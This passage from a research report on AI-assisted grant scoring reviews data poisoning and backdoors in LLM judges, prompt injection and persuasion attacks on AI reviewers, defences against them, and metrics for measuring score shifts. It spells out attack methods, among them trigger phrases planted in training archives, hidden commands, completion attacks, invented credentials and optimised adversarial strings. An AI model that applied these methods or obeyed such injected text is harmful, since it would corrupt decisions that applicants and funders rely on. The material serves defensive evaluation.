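The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model's weights, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A funder that fine-tunes a model on a small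 archive with a high learning rate may therefore make an attack easier.

### Poisoning a model that gives scores

Tong and colleagues tested a backdoor that, unlike those above, changes a score. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to judge other models' answers, using 100,000 examples of answers with marks from 1 to 5, and planted a trigger in 10% of the examples. They also trained a second model, the candidate, to include the trigger in every answer, then had the judge mark its answers to 80 questions.

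The attacker had one of three levels of access. At the lowest, which the paper calls web poisoning, the attacker could add the trigger to texts but not change their marks, so only answers that had already earned a 5 received it. A malicious annotator could change the marks too, but had no say over which examples went into training. An attacker with full control chose the examples as well. With the trigger "cf", a meaningless pair of letters, the results were as follows:

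| Attacker's access | Mean score, clean judge | Mean score, poisoned judge | Answers given a 5 by the poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Text and marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Full control | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was not poisoned, gave the answers in the last row an average score of 1.61, so the poisoned judge gave nearly full marks to poor answers. When the attacker had full control, even a 1% dose raised the mean score from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave a 5 in 81% of cases. Judges built on two other open models, Qwen and Llama, were almost as easy to corrupt at the 10% dose.

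The row for text-only access is the most relevant to an outsider. A group of the funder's applicants could write "tessellated inquiry" into strong applications and let the human panels award honest 9s. A model trained on the archive would then learn to associate the phrase with high marks. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, this kind of poisoning raised the mean score by about one point and almost never produced a 5. It produced no gain with subtler triggers, such as a particular writing style or sentence structure. Even the one-point rise calls for some caution, because the clean judge's mean for the style trigger ranged from 1.55 to 2.38 across the three access levels, although the judge was unchanged.

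When the judge had to pick the better of two answers, only full control changed the candidate's win rate much, raising it from 22.5% to 95%. Control over texts and marks left it about the same.

Two weaknesses in the design limit what these figures can show. First, the paper gives two descriptions of its "before" scores, one in which only the judge is changed and one in which both the judge and the candidate are. If the second is correct, the comparison mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the training. This probably matters little for "cf", which gives a clean judge no reason to award a higher mark. Second, the check for side effects measures how often the judge agrees with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers. Even the clean judge agreed only 42.5% of the time, so the check could miss a fair amount of damage.

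Tong and colleagues report doses of poisoned data as percentages, and their 1% is 1,000 examples. Most research funders would face far fewer doctored records than that, and perhaps don't hold many more than 1,000 records in total. The fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. If so, poisoning 1% of a small archive might do nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how few poisoned records it takes to corrupt an LLM judge.

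### How far the results reach

The finding about 250 documents spread quickly, sometimes in a broader form than the experiments support. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* presents it as a general rule that success depends on the number of poisoned samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning of training data more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a leading commercial model. It notes that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

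Hu and colleagues' follow-up, released in October 2026, supports that caution. They poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent take a specific harmful action. The backdoor survived post-training and grew stronger with model size. Clean models never took the harmful action, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger.

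In most of those runs, 0.1% of the data was poisoned. In the largest model, 2,500 poisoned documents (about 500,000 tokens) had only a faint effect, and that result comes from a single training run. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents and slightly fewer tokens. They may have succeeded with less because gibberish is a less demanding behaviour, because their models never went through post-training, or both. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens throughout, so reducing the number of poisoned documents also reduced their share. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that only the number matters.

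It is also unclear how model size affects vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend only for prompt leaking. Commercial developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Souly and colleagues' largest model, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000007% of that total. If the number of poisoned documents needed really is constant, that attack would still work, but nobody has tested it at that scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and checking whether they survive.

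In all the pre-training experiments described here, the researchers also put the poison into the dataset themselves. A real attacker would have to get the poison past crawlers, duplicate removal and quality filters. Hu and colleagues cite work by Graf and colleagues from earlier in 2026, which found that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, so access looks less like a decisive obstacle than it did a year ago. A larger gap for the funder is that none of these pre-training studies measured a change in a score. The evidence that poisoning can improve a score comes from fine-tuning, where the attacker needs the kind of access an insider or data supplier has.

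### What filtering and later training remove

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to be very good to prevent it. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 documents containing the gibberish attack. A filter that catches 75% of them leaves 250, which is enough for the attack to work. The filter would have to catch 90% to leave only 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and the attacker could respond by planting more.

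Filters are also designed to detect particular faults. Zhang and colleagues expect that a perplexity filter might catch gibberish and a toxicity filter might catch some of the harmful dialogues. They think documents teaching a false belief would probably pass, since they read like normal English. They did not test any of this. Detection is harder in the funder's archive, because a doctored record can be an ordinary application with the wrong number attached. The funder could detect it by comparing the record with the panel's original minutes, but not by reading the text.

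Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean data, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Continued clean pre-training of Pythia weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. It also made the backdoor more precise, because the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, so an incomplete clean-up could make a backdoor harder to find.

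They also tried training directly against the planted behaviour, using examples of German questions answered in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But a developer can only write such examples if it has some idea of what the attacker planted.

This may explain why some of Zhang and colleagues' attacks survived post-training and one did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it could overwrite a backdoor that made the model comply. The backdoor that produced gibberish remained because safety training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a strange string of characters. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fit this account less well, since they found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models, although they had inserted them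 by fine-tuning and not in pre-training. If the account is right, more clean records will help the funder only if some of them contain "tessellated inquiry" alongside an ordinary score.

Tong and colleagues compared three repairs for their poisoned judge. Showing it five worked examples of good marking barely helped, and it still gave a 5 to 75% of the candidate's answers. Further fine-tuning on clean data brought the mean score down from 4.90 to 2.79. The best repair was to average its weights with those of another judge fine-tuned from the same base model:

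$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_B$$

Averaging the two judges lowered the mean score to 1.62 and eliminated the 5s, although both had trained on poisoned data. Tong and colleagues attribute this to averaging diluting the backdoor, an explanation that is easier to understand when only one of the two models carries it. Averaging did not reduce the milder inflation from text-only access, where the mean went from 2.33 to 2.38. It would probably not remove a backdoor in the base model either, since both judges would have inherited it.

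A developer can also check a poisoned model's output without changing the model. The *Nature Medicine* team built a screen that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established relationships between medical concepts. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. The screen needs a reference for what is true. A funder has no such reference for the score an application deserves, so it would have to pay human reviewers to rescore a sample.

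## Decision manipulation: how text in a document changes the model's assessment

An applicant who can't reach the funder's training data can often still change the model's assessment through the text of the application. The applicant can add instructions to the model, real or invented evidence, praise alone, or characters that happen to push a particular model towards a higher score. The applicant can also reword the application without adding anything. Any of this text can be visible to human readers or hidden from them, which makes no difference to a model that receives only the extracted characters.

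### Commands

Instruction injection exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions in its context. Wang and colleagues, who built a filter called DataFilter against such commands, describe direct orders and also a completion attack, which imitates the layout of a conversation. The injected text gives a plausible answer to the employer's question, so that the task looks finished, and then adds a fake request that appears to come from the employer. Because models learn to follow instructions from examples with a similar layout, the model may treat the fake request as real.

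An attacker can also make a false statement about the task itself. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in hiring by asking models to rate 150 candidate-job pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match, with text hidden in the candidates' profiles. Text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job requirements was usually the most effective of the four kinds they tested. This text lowered the standard a candidate had to meet, but it also contained direct orders to give a high rating, so the experiment can't show how much the lower standard contributed to the effect.

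### Added evidence

Data injection works without instructions to the model, because the funder wants the model to reward relevant experience and the model usually has no record to check a claim against.

Mu and colleagues tested two kinds of hidden text in résumés. One was a repeated list of keywords from the job advertisement, whether or not the candidate had those skills. The other was an invented job with an employer, dates and duties that fitted the advertisement. The invented job worked better than the keywords on every model. One plausible reason is that a job entry looks like the evidence a résumé normally contains, whereas a list shows only that somebody knows the right words.

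An entire document can be fabricated. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of manipulation in AI peer review, cites a study called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers without running any real experiments. Language models that reviewed the papers could still assess them favourably.

### Praise and rewording

Self-praise can also work, though it is less obvious why, since it gives the model no information about the quality of the work. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested this with mathematics because persuasive language can't make a wrong answer correct. They generated solutions with deliberate errors, added sentences based on seven persuasion techniques, and had 14 models score the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5. All the models were susceptible, though the increases were mostly a few per cent. The most effective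 technique was to claim that the model had approved of similar reasoning before.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that models trained on human-like conversation may have absorbed its social conventions, such as rewarding effort, but they didn't test this. Some of their persuasive sentences would also be evidence if true, such as a statement that an expert has checked the solution. Appeals to pity lowered the scores from one large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, on all six sets of problems, perhaps because the example they print admits that the solution may have limitations. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that rhetoric itself sways models. It compared 41 ways of writing a misleading explanation for models that judge answers about images, and the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not predict how far the explanations misled the judges.

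An applicant can also change a document's emphasis without changing its facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 conference submissions in opposite directions along each of six dimensions. The five AI reviewers were most affected by how strongly the text stressed its reported results and how confidently it claimed to be new. More sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference. Cautious claims of novelty hurt a paper more than confident ones helped it, so an author who hedges appropriately may be at a disadvantage. Confident writing often accompanies strong work, which may be why the models treat it as a sign of merit. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the science, but their automatic checks covered only structural features such as citations and equations, so some rewrites may have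 changed more than the emphasis.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, set tighter limits on what could be changed. Their system could rewrite a paper's introduction, discussion and account of related work, and rephrase its methods, but could not change the data, figures, equations or numerical results. In each of up to eight rounds, it used the AI reviewers' comments to revise the paper, obtained new reviews and kept the revision only if they were more favourable. This raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Stressing a paper's strengths worked reliably, while attempts to answer criticisms often backfired. The reviewers could also mistake a discussion of a limitation for a solution to it.

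### Strings found by automated search

The last kind of injected text need not mean anything to a human reader. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, which searches for a string $s$ that makes a judge choose the attacker's answer over its rivals. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses, which can be written as

$$L(s) = L_{\text{verdict}}(s) + \alpha\,L_{\text{position}}(s) + \beta\,L_{\text{fluency}}(s)$$

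The first loss is low when the judge is likely to produce the desired verdict. The second is low when the judge is likely to do so wherever the answer appears in the list of candidates. The third is low when the string reads naturally enough to escape detection. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third losses count.

Such strings can be very short. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used search to find single tokens, appended them to wrong answers and tested them on eight judges. It counted an attack as successful if any token from a large pool worked, a measure that fits an attacker who can try hundreds of tokens. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers consisting only of punctuation as correct in up to 35% of cases. The judges in these tests are older models, and a string found for one model may fail on another. Wang and colleagues consider optimised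 attacks harder to mount against closed commercial models, and did not include such attacks in their tests of DataFilter.

### Changing a decision without adding a fact

Most of these experiments leave it unclear whether the new verdict is wrong, because a different decision may be right if the injected text adds a fact. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) presents an attack that removes this doubt. The main target was Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, a choice from a list or a score. Earlier work found that explicit commands steered just 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target.

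If the correct decision is $D^{*} = R(F)$, where $F$ is the facts of the case and $R$ is the rule that the question applies, then text that changes neither $F$ nor $R$ cannot change $D^{*}$. If the model was right before it read such text and then changes its decision, the new decision must be wrong.

The attacker can add up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each, which the application labels as external. A model writes them using one of four approaches:

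- reinterpreting a fact that is already in the record;
- adding a step of reasoning that leads from the same facts to another conclusion;
- proposing a different reading of the question's criterion;
- arguing that a wrong answer has better support than the right one.

A separately prompted model then discards any comment that states a new fact about the case, contradicts the record, alters the question, demands a particular answer or claims official authority. This model isn't shown the correct decision or how well a comment worked, so the search can't steer it towards approving successful comments. The search keeps building on the comments that move Jev's answer furthest until the decision flips.

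In one example, the record is a sarcastic film review that recommends the film to "frat boys". Two comments describe this as praise, and Jev's rating of the review rises from 0.50 (negative) to 2.01 (neutral) on a scale from 0 to 4.

Wang, Chi and Jiang attacked 216 decisions that Jev had got right. They counted a flip only if the answer crossed the boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. Another model, not used in the search, then checked the comments for new facts and other violations.

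| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Flipped | Flips that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 91 | 20 | 16 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a long story | 67 | 44 | 40 |
| Rating the sentiment of a review | 58 | 11 | 9 |
| All | 216 | 75 | 65 |

The attack flipped 34.7% of the decisions, or 30.1% after the check. An earlier attack, JevOut, flipped 56.6%, but 99 of its 125 successes added new facts and only 24 passed the same check. Asking Jev again with no added text flipped the decision in 1.4% of cases. Five other models were more vulnerable than Jev, with 47% to 67% of their correct decisions flipped. Two human annotators examined 30 of the successes on Jev, and in no case did both judge that the comment had introduced a new fact.

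The weak point is $R$, because the most effective approach was to propose another reading of the criterion, which a sceptic could call a change to the rule. Wang, Chi and Jiang anticipate this objection and report that the attack still works without that approach, with 15 flips compared with 20 on a subset of the cases. They also concede that the wording of a question rarely settles how its criterion applies to every case. Where it doesn't, the claim that a decision is wrong depends on the benchmark's answer, which can be open to argument, as with the sentiment of a sarcastic review. Jev's decisions were also easiest to change on the long stories. A score for "originality" in a grant application leaves at least as much room for interpretation, though nobody tested one here.

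### What each defence acts on

Some defences train a model to put the operator's instructions first. Mu and colleagues used a variant of this training. They took 10,000 ordinary examples, inserted an unrelated instruction at a random point in each text, and trained the model to point out that instruction instead of obeying it. The inserted instructions were harmless, so the model had to learn to recognise them because they were out of place, not because they sounded malicious.

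DataFilter cleans the text before the judging model receives it, without changing the model itself. Wang and colleagues observed that prompt injections use imperative sentences to give commands. Deleting every imperative would also remove harmless text, such as a to-do list in an email, so they trained a small model to compare the document with the user's task and remove only the injected commands. Across several benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while the usefulness of the answers fell by about 1%. Repeating the user's task after the document, a much simpler precaution, left the attack success rate at 22.8%.

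Even a perfect version of this filter would do nothing about an invented prize. Let $d$ be an honest application, $d'$ the same application with the prize added, and $f$ a filter that removes every command and nothing else. Neither version contains a command, so $f(d) = d$ and $f(d') = d'$. If $S$ is the model's score, then

$$S(f(d')) - S(f(d)) = S(d') - S(d)$$

and the applicant keeps the whole benefit of the lie. The same holds for flattering prose. A model that ranks instructions by source has no instruction to rank in either case.

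Defences are less clear-cut in practice. Mu and colleagues compared their training with a line in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The table gives the share of candidates whose rating rose.

| Hidden text | No defence | Warning in prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
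| Relaxed job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

Training against misplaced instructions also helped against invented experience. But the invented job was inside web-page code, next to labels marking it as hidden and a claim that the candidate met every requirement. Those cues probably exposed it, and a false job in the ordinary employment history would have none of them. The defences also lowered the ratings of honest candidates. The model rated 46.2% of untampered profiles as potential or strong matches without any defence, 35.9% after the training and 26.8% with both measures.

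Reading the page only as an image counters hidden text, because white-on-white text disappears. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) instead tested a reviewing system that receives each PDF as both text and image. The system detected the injected text in 8 of 50 papers. Its developers think the mismatch between the two versions helped, although the mismatch was also present in the 42 papers where the system missed the injection. Using images also gives attackers another way to manipulate the review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a benchmark in which changes to figures alone altered reviewers' scores. Nor does reading pages as images help against open persuasion, since the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues misled were all reading finished PDFs.

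Wang, Chi and Jiang tested four defences on Jev: two ways of marking untrusted text, a warning that the comments were unverified opinions, and a repetition of the task. Each blocked 41% to 57% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. When the attacker could adapt the comments to the defence, successful attacks fell by only 24% to 38%.

Their own defence, the Provenance Gate, filters comments by author rather than content. It runs the model on only the case record and additions from authorised sources, and returns that decision. If the decision with all the comments included is different, the gate holds the change and reports it. It stopped all 75 attacks that had succeeded on Jev and every one that had succeeded on the other models. The design almost guarantees this result, because an outsider's words cannot affect the decision the gate returns as long as the source labels are right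 and the model gives identical answers to identical inputs.

The drawback is that the gate also blocks an outsider who points out a genuine mistake, unless an authorised reviewer takes up the point. The gate also checks whether authorised additions change the rule instead of the facts. This check wrongly stopped 45.5% of legitimate updates on the smallest model and none on Jev. The funder could use such a gate for unsolicited comments about an application, but not for the application itself, because without the applicant's words there would be nothing to score.

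Invented qualifications need to be checked outside the document, for example by asking the body that supposedly awarded a prize, but there is no equivalent check for slanted prose. Li and colleagues told their AI reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to rewording.

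### Where manipulation ends and advocacy or lying begins

In the four-way comparison, a hidden command, an invented prize and a well-written paragraph all appear as text effects. A funder that wants to punish some of these and tolerate others needs another criterion, such as whether the applicant hid the text from human readers, whether the text gives the model instructions, or whether it is false.

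| Text | Concealed from human readers | Instructs the model | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command to recommend the candidate | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Hidden list of true skills | Yes | No | No |
| Openly boastful cover letter | No | No | Only if its claims are |

Falsehood is the least useful criterion here, though it is the most familiar. A command is neither true nor false, although it may come with a false claim. Openly listing an invented degree on a résumé is lying whether a person or a model reads it, and employers' rules against it long predate language models.

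The test of instructions catches the command, even when an applicant writes it openly, but misses the list of skills. A candidate could defend the list as a harmless aid to a clumsy model, since every item on it is true, but the model and the recruiter are then reading different documents, and the recruiter can't object to repetition they never see. Concealment therefore seems the better ground for complaint. The purpose of the hidden text also matters, because files can contain innocent invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

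The boastful letter passes both of these tests. The recruiter can read it, discount it and ask about it at interview, as recruiters always have. If a model overrates the letter, the problem is the model's poor judgment, since the applicant has done nothing new.

Wang, Chi and Jiang instead define a change of decision as legitimate only if it results from an authorised source changing the facts, whether or not the text is persuasive or true. This definition works for comments by outsiders. In a grant application, however, the applicant is the authorised source of most facts, so a decision changed by an invented prize would count as legitimate.

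The revisions that Yang and colleagues produced are the hardest case. They are visible, contain no instructions to the model and are meant to leave the evidence unchanged, and Yang and colleagues say no current conference policy forbids them. But the system chose them because they raised an AI reviewer's opinion of the paper. A human editor who tailors a proposal to a known panel does much the same, but more slowly and without being able to test drafts on a copy of the panel. Banning the practice would be difficult without also banning help with writing, so the funder probably has to address the problem by giving the model less influence over the decision.

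## How to measure the effect of injected text

Before the funder decides how much influence to give its model, it needs to know how much a hidden sentence can change a score. The simplest test is to score each application in a set several times as submitted (the control runs) and several times with the sentence added, using the same model, rubric and settings. The difference between the two average scores estimates the sentence's effect.

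A provider can update a commercial model without changing its name, which makes it harder to keep everything except the injected text the same. When Wu and Lim (2026) tested prompt injection on the commercial model Jev in *Decision Hijacking*, they treated any answer from a different version as a failed call. In their repeated-call experiments, they also interleaved the runs with and without injected text, so that any drift in the service would affect both.

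### Score shifts and decision flips

Let $S^O_{ir}$ be the score of application $i$ in run $r$ of the original version, and $S^A_{ir}$ its score in run $r$ of the altered version. There are $N$ applications and $R$ runs of each version, and a bar marks an average over runs. The score shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar S^A_i - \bar S^O_i\right)$$

Whether a shift of 0.5 is large depends on how much scores vary when nothing changes. The standard deviation of repeated control scores, pooled over all applications, measures this:

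$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(R-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(S^O_{ir} - \bar S^O_i\right)^2}$$

The relative shift is $\Delta/\sigma$. If $\Delta$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the altered version will outscore the original in almost every pair of single runs. If $\sigma$ is instead 0.5 and the variation is roughly normal, it will do so in only about 76% of pairs.

To count decision flips, the funder needs its cut-off, $c$. The upward flip rate is the share of rejected applications that the injected text gets accepted:

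$$F_{\uparrow} = \frac{\text{number of applications with } \bar S^O_i < c \le \bar S^A_i}{\text{number of applications with } \bar S^O_i < c}$$

The downward rate $F_{\downarrow}$ is the share of accepted applications that fall below the cut-off after the text is injected. Researchers need both the upward and downward rates because injected text can backfire. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) found that some invented endorsements lowered a paper's score. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for AI peer review, reports how often scores rose, how often they fell, and by how much. If the funder scores each application only once, it should count flips between single runs, because averaging several runs would make its decisions look steadier than they are.

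### Ten applications and two models

Suppose the funder tests the same hidden sentence on two models that happen to give the same control scores. The cut-off is 7.

| Application | Control score | Model A with the sentence | Model B with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
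| 7 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |

Model A adds 0.5 to every score, so the score shift is 0.5. Of the seven applications that scored below 7 in the control runs, only application 7 now passes, so the upward flip rate is one in seven, or 14%. Model B adds 1.9 to the three lowest scores and nothing to the others. Its score shift is larger, at $3 \times 1.9 / 10 = 0.57$, but no application flips.

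The injected text shifts Model B's scores more but flips more of Model A's decisions, so the two measures disagree about which model is more vulnerable. With a cut-off of 5.8, the flip rates would reverse, with Model B flipping all three rejections and Model A flipping none. Neither measure can replace the other, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without the cut-off and the control scores.

A funder with a fixed number of grants cares about rank. The rank change for an application is its place in the control ranking minus its place in the ranking with injected text, so a positive number is a gain. Suppose the funder awards four grants and only applicant 2 adds the sentence. On Model B, that application rises from joint eighth to fourth and takes the last grant from application 7, although its score of 6.9 would have missed the cut-off of 7. On Model A, nobody's rank would change if all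 ten applicants added the sentence. A study of rankings therefore has to state how many of the competing documents contained injected text.

### Attack success rates

As with backdoors, the attack success rate depends on what counts as a success and on the number of attempts. If each altered application passes in 40% of runs, about 92% of applications should pass at least once in five runs, but only 32% at least three times. Wu and Lim report both the success rate per call and the share of applications that pass at least three of five runs.

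Studies can also define success as any rise in score or only as a rise that changes the decision. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured both. With one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, a hidden command raised the scores of 22% of the papers tested from one conference but raised none to the study's threshold of 8 out of 10.

Sahoo and colleagues combine several outcomes in one number. For a paper scored out of 35, their vulnerability score is

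$$0.2\,\frac{\max(0,\, S^A - S^O)}{35} + 0.4\,\mu + 0.4\,\Omega\,\frac{S^A}{35}$$

where $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how serious the change of decision is. $\Omega$ is 1 for an empty conference template, 0.6 for a paper that human reviewers rejected and 0.1 for one they accepted. The formula reflects the sensible idea that accepting an empty template is worse than overrating a good paper. But the first term turns every fall in score into zero, so random variation can only add to it. The last term can be positive even if the attack does nothing. A rejected paper that scores 14 with and without the injected text still gets a vulnerability score of $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 14/35 = 0.096$.

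### Probabilities and distributions

Some models report a probability for each option, which can reveal an influence too weak to change the choice. If $t$ is the option the attacker wants, the average change is

$$\Delta p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p^A_i(t) - p^O_i(t)\right]$$

In Wu and Lim's test of commands written for other AI systems, the probability of the attacker's option rose by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose that option in only 1.8% of cases. Whether the decision changes depends on the decision margin, which is the probability of the right options minus the probability of the attacker's option. With two options, raising the attacker's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 doesn't change the decision, but raising it from 0.48 to 0.52 does.

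The scores themselves also form a distribution, and a mean can miss a change in its shape. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W = \int \left|F_A(s) - F_O(s)\right|\,ds$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. Suppose an application always scores 5 in control runs, but with the injected text it scores 3 half the time and 7 the other half. The mean shift is 0 and $W$ is 2, and the application now has an even chance of meeting a cut-off of 7. For Models A and B, $W$ equals the mean shift because no score fell. Over a whole set of applications, $W$ depends only on the distribution of scores, so it doesn't change if two applicants swap scores.

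Researchers compare the content of reviews in a similar way. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over topics $k$, with $M$ as their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A hidden request for praise raised the average rating by about 0.35 across 1,441 papers, but the divergence between the topics of the reviews was at most 0.001. An editor who checked only whether the reviews covered the usual topics would have noticed nothing.

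### How much scores move without an attack

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. She set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. The outcome (win, tie or loss) still changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Close calls changed most often, with 43.4% of exact ties changing compared with about 5% of the clearest verdicts. Even the overall score was too unstable to rank closely matched models, as three identical runs placed one model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

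Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, so her rate is probably higher than most. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), only about 3% of Jev's verdicts on one set of answers changed over five passes, and all of those had an average probability within 0.1 of the cut-off. Stability can also differ between criteria. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that some models rated the coherence of summaries consistently but their fluency very inconsistently. The funder therefore has to measure the variation in its own system for each criterion.

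Scores also depend on a text's surroundings and position. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name, place or date. Seven models then rated how similar in meaning the original and altered passages were, from 0 to 100. The researchers varied where the altered sentence appeared and surrounded it with either its original neighbours or sentences from an unrelated article.

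An altered meaning should lower the rating, but the models disagreed widely about how much. For a single sentence and its negation, the models' average ratings ranged from 18 to 52. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 rated passages lower when the change came in the first half than in the second, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively, while the other models showed little such bias. Unrelated surrounding text raised the ratings in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Removing the descriptions of score bands from the prompt raised Gemma's average for negated passages from 81 to 91 and reduced its position effect from 6 points to 0.9.

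Aksoy and colleagues also had Gemma compare passages with themselves. Under three of four prompts, Gemma gave identical passages a score of 100 in more than 99% of cases. Under the fourth, Gemma had to break each passage into short factual statements, which a program then matched. Identical passages averaged only 58 with this method because Gemma often split the same text into different statements. An altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time, so the method could barely detect the alterations.

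These are similarity ratings, so the effect sizes do not apply to grant scores. But the ratings show why the funder should compare unaltered applications with themselves before testing an attack, and why a result for one prompt and position may not hold for another.

### Errors that create or hide an effect

Without control runs, a researcher may mistake a model's usual tendency to score high for the effect of an attack. Comparing the model's scores with human scores doesn't solve this. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that models scored papers much more favourably than human reviewers did even without an injection. Repeating the runs doesn't correct such a bias, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A constant bias cancels out of the score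 shift because it affects the injected and control versions equally, but it still changes the flip rate by moving the control scores closer to or further from the cut-off.

Adding any text changes a document's length and may move its other contents, so a study also needs a version with neutral text of the same length in the same place. If $\bar S^N$ is the average score of that version, the total shift splits into two parts:

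$$\bar S^A - \bar S^O = (\bar S^A - \bar S^N) + (\bar S^N - \bar S^O)$$

The first bracket is the effect of what the injected text says, and the second is the effect of adding any text at all. Wu and Lim tested whether a command had more effect on Jev when it was introduced as directly related to the task than when it was introduced with the neutral words "Additional material appears here". The task-related description raised the probability of the attacker's option by 0.003 more than the neutral words did, well below the 0.02 that Wu and Lim had set in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, compared short and long commands in student essays and research papers but had no neutral text of matching length, so their finding that long commands work better may partly reflect length.

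Flips that would have occurred on any rerun are harder to spot, because each looks like a successful attack. Let $D_{OA}$ be the share of documents whose outcome differs between an original and an altered run, and $D_{OO}$ and $D_{AA}$ the shares that differ between two runs of the same version. Yorke's correction, which she devised for changes to a judge's instructions, works for injected text too:

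$$\text{excess} = D_{OA} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{OO} + D_{AA}\right)$$

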